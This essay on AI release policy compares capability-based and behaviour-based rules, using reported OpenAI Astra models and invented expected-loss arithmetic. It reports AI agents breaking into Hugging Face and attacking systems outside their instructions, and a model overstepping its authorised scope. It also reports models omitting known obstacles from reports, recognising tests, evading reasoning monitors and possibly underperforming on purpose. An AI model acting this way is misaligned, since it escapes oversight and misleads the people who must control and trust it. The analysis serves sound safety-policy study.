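Testing a model without safeguards resembles an estimate of what Smith called gross capability, and testing it with safeguards resembles an estimate of net capability. The September figures for Astra show why developers need both results. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests in which users tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by a factor of almost five. But if Astra is more than five times as likely as Sol to succeed once a request gets through, an attacker can still achieve more with Astra. Sol never took over AISI's hardest simulated network, while Astra did so in every completed run, so better refusals couldn't have made Astra the less useful of the two for an attack on that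 network. (OpenAI also has filters and monitors outside the model, which these refusal rates leave out.)

The comparison with Smith's terms fails in several ways. Even with its safeguards on, a model that attacks an undefended network meets only part of the opposition that an estimate of net capability should include, because a real company might have guards, alarms and repaired software. Testers can vary the model's safeguards and the target's defences separately:

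| | Undefended target | Well-defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards off** | Closest to gross capability | What a thief with the model's weights might achieve |
| **Safeguards on** | What a user of the public product might do to an easy target | Closest to net capability |

A model's refusals are part of the model, so a thief who takes the model can train them away. This also differs from the military case, where an enemy's army is separate from one's own.

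The comparison is weakest when the model itself is the danger. If a model chooses not to attack, nothing outside it has stopped it. Its restraint corresponds to what Smith would have called intention, though a developer may count it as a safeguard. If a test with all safeguards on ends without an attack, the model may not have tried or a filter may have stopped it. Testers have to count attempts separately from blocked attempts, because a model that tries every day will eventually find a gap in the filter.

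### Releasing Astra with limits

OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it had established what Astra could do. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), early results in August were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped one kind of training for its newest models for two weeks, and estimated that its expanded monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored.

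By 1 September, OpenAI had direct evidence that Astra could find and exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it found a way to run commands on a computer whose user had only opened a file in a well-protected browser. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

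OpenAI released the model two days later, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later.

OpenAI also relied on evidence about behaviour. It had built a test from a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The test gave models the hardest tasks from that evaluation and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This result is reassuring about similar situations but not about all others, since Astra completed attacks outside its instructions in 29.2% of AISI's runs.

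### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that would be unsafe.

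Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved at complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing. Jain described a tradeoff between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but one that never gives up may try to get around its restrictions, and a test that counts only completed tasks would still score it above one that gives up easily.

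OpenAI could restrict Astra's advanced cyber functions and still sell the rest of the model, because most customers don't need to find unknown flaws in software. It couldn't deal with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults this way, because any customer might give the agent a long task, and the agent might overstep while preparing a report or moving files. OpenAI had to change the model's behaviour, supervise it much more closely or withhold it.

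OpenAI placed all three of the later releases discussed below at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so that level can't explain why it released them and not GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Model | Behaviour in OpenAI's own tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | More likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within scope | Released in September with limits on advanced cyber functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse at staying within scope and reporting its work | Shelved in September |
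| GPT-6.1 Terra | More likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and disclose problems | Released widely in October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work | Released in November |

Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra kept the protections built for Astra. OpenAI suggests using Terra for jobs such as entering invoices into accounting software, so a model's capability level is a poor guide to what most customers will do with it.

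The November decision is harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared nearly two months after OpenAI held back its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Poor reporting was one of the faults that had stopped that release, yet the blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's admission that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports. The new model may well have been much better than the cancelled one, but Jain's published remarks include no figure for the release standard, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of it or by how much GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded it.

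OpenAI also classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High but not Critical in biology. The "not Critical" part is harder to support because it sets an upper bound on what the model can do. Thezvi reports slightly worse results than before on High-level biological tests and a small improvement on Critical-level ones. He doubts that the model deserves the Critical label but isn't confident, partly because it might have underperformed on purpose. For Astra's cyber skills, OpenAI had acted as soon as it couldn't rule out the higher level. Whether it applies the same standard in biology can matter more than a few points on a test.

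OpenAI's framework has changed more slowly than its models. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra was close to that level, OpenAI promised an approach that would go beyond the framework and require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 thresholds in late October.

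OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what the company now does at each stage. During training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, and its most advanced models have no live internet access. It relies more on good behaviour once employees and then customers give the model wider access. This order makes sense because a developer can remove a model's internet connection without knowing what the model would do with it.

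### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a model will handle a million uses in a year. A serious attack is attempted by someone, or by the model itself, in 1 use out of 100,000. Each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and each success does 1,000 units of harm. The expected loss is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.30 \times 1{,}000 = 3{,}000$$

The developer can buy a safeguard that costs 2,000 units and stops 90% of the attacks.

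| | 1 attempt in 100,000 uses | 1 attempt in 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts | 10 | 1 |
| Expected loss without the safeguard | 3,000 | 300 |
| Loss that the safeguard prevents | 2,700 | 270 |
| Cost of the safeguard | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Net benefit | 700 | −1,730 |

A developer that compares expected losses buys the safeguard in the first case but not in the second. Suppose it instead follows a rule based on capability alone, which requires the safeguard whenever a directed attack succeeds more than 10% of the time. It then buys the safeguard in both cases, because the success rate is 30% in each.

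To find the point at which the decision changes, let *N* be the number of uses, *s* the success rate, *H* the harm from each success, *e* the share of attacks that the safeguard stops and *C* its cost. The safeguard is worth buying if the rate of attempts is above

$$\frac{C}{N s H e} = \frac{2{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.30 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.90} \approx \frac{1}{135{,}000}$$

If the developer estimates 1 attempt in 100,000 uses and that estimate is more than about 35% too high, the developer should not have spent the money. Forecasts like those by Jones and colleagues, which are usually right to within a factor of ten, are too imprecise to settle this case, but they would be precise enough if the estimated rate were 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 million.

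### When each rule is reasonable

Comparing expected losses works best when the developer has a long record of similar uses, the possible harm is limited, and the rate of attempts changes slowly. A company that has sold the same invoice-reading agent for two years may know the agent's accident rate well enough to choose safeguards this way.

The rule based on capability is more reasonable when the rate could jump. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that there will be 1 attempt in a million uses, but sees a 1% chance that a trick for getting around refusals will spread and raise the rate to 1 in 1,000. In that unlikely case the model would cause a loss of 300,000 units, of which the safeguard would prevent 270,000. Over both possibilities, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of

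$$0.99 \times 270 + 0.01 \times 270{,}000 \approx 2{,}967$$

which is more than its cost. Almost all of its value comes from a situation that will probably never happen. The same trick might also weaken the safeguard, but it would still be worth buying if it stopped at least 58% of attacks after the jump.

How quickly the developer can react also matters. After the jump, the model causes about 5,800 units of loss a week. A developer that can add the safeguard within a week can reasonably wait and watch the rate. If the developer needs six months, the model would cause about 150,000 units of loss in the meantime. A developer that has published the model's weights can't add the safeguard to copies people have already downloaded. For this reason, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has.

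The decision also depends on who bears the loss. If other people suffer nine-tenths of the harm and the developer counts only its own share, the safeguard saves the developer 270 units even in the first case, so the developer won't pay 2,000 for it. A capability threshold set by a regulator avoids this problem because the developer doesn't choose whose losses to count.

### Are capability rules too cautious?

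In the second column of the example, a developer that follows the capability rule accepts a loss of 2,000 units to prevent a loss of 270. The larger loss may fall mostly on users. If each wrongly blocked use is a loss of 1 unit, blocking 0.2% of a million legitimate uses adds up to 2,000. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity.

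But a model that reaches a threshold can still be released. OpenAI released at least four models at its Critical level: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It released Terra to a very wide group of customers. A capability rule can require developers to investigate and prepare, with the strength of the safeguards depending on what they learn about users and the model. The objection is much stronger against a rule that bans every model above a threshold.

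A capability rule can also be too lax. Suppose an attack succeeds only 1% of the time, well below the 10% threshold, but someone attempts it in 1 of every 1,000 uses. The expected loss is 10,000 units, and the same safeguard would prevent 9,000 of them, but a developer that looked only at capability would not add it. Common, unskilled misuse and a model's frequent small accidents can both fall below the threshold in this way.

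Another complaint is that restricting one model achieves little if attackers can use a rival's. OpenAI's framework allows for this by letting the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

This reasoning is sound for one company but can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two developers each face the expected loss of 3,000 in the first column. If only one buys the safeguard and every attacker it stops switches to the other model, that developer has spent 2,000 and prevented nothing. If both buy it, an attacker needs to get past only one of the two safeguards, each of which stops 90% of attacks. If the safeguards fail independently, together they stop 81% of attacks (0.9²), which prevents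 4,860 of the combined loss of 6,000 at a cost of 4,000. Neither developer would buy the safeguard alone, even though the loss prevented when both buy it exceeds the cost.

OpenAI's leaders have since argued for common standards partly on these grounds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports on a post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. This would let companies compare models on a common scale, but perplexity does not directly measure any particular danger. Two models could predict text equally well and differ greatly in what they can do to a network, depending on their later training and tools.

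### Is evidence about behaviour strong enough?

The main weakness of rules based on behaviour is that good behaviour is hard to prove, and harder still if models recognise tests more often. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Thezvi argues that similar scores on behavioural tests therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground.

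A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a model misbehaves at some true rate when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If *g* is the share of tests that it recognises, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate}}{1-g}$$

A measured rate of 0.5% means a true rate of 1% if the model recognises half of its tests, but 5% if it recognises nine in ten. Two models with identical scores could therefore differ fivefold in how often they misbehave in use. This calculation makes the extreme assumption that a model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, and thezvi gives no estimate of *g*. His argument is a good reason to measure recognition alongside behaviour, but it doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse than its predecessor.

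The evidence can be too weak to justify a release but good enough to stop one. OpenAI didn't need to know GPT-6.1 Astra's exact rate of overstepping in real use to conclude that the model was worse than it should be. If models tend to hide bad behaviour in tests, a model that misbehaves openly is unlikely to be safer than it looks. Developers can therefore act on bad results fairly quickly and demand much more evidence before they rely on good ones.

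Developers can also rely less on a model's good behaviour. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, Riley describes a version of Astra for authorised security research that OpenAI trained to act only on targets a researcher is allowed to test. The training lowers the chance that the model will attack something else. A network connection that reaches only those targets would limit the damage if the training failed.

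Most of the evidence for both kinds of estimate comes from the companies that want to release the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check this evidence with access to confidential information, and defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper also proposes that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding that Astra rarely oversteps might lapse when OpenAI gives the model a new tool.

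Barnett and Thiergart would go further and require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations and have outside experts review them. They would stop development if the stakes are high and the experts don't find the assumptions very likely to be true. Applied strictly, this rule would halt many projects, because Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet justify some of the assumptions about models acting alone. Regulators could start by requiring publication, which would at least show whether a decision to release a model depends on what it can't do, what it probably won't do, or a tested safeguard.
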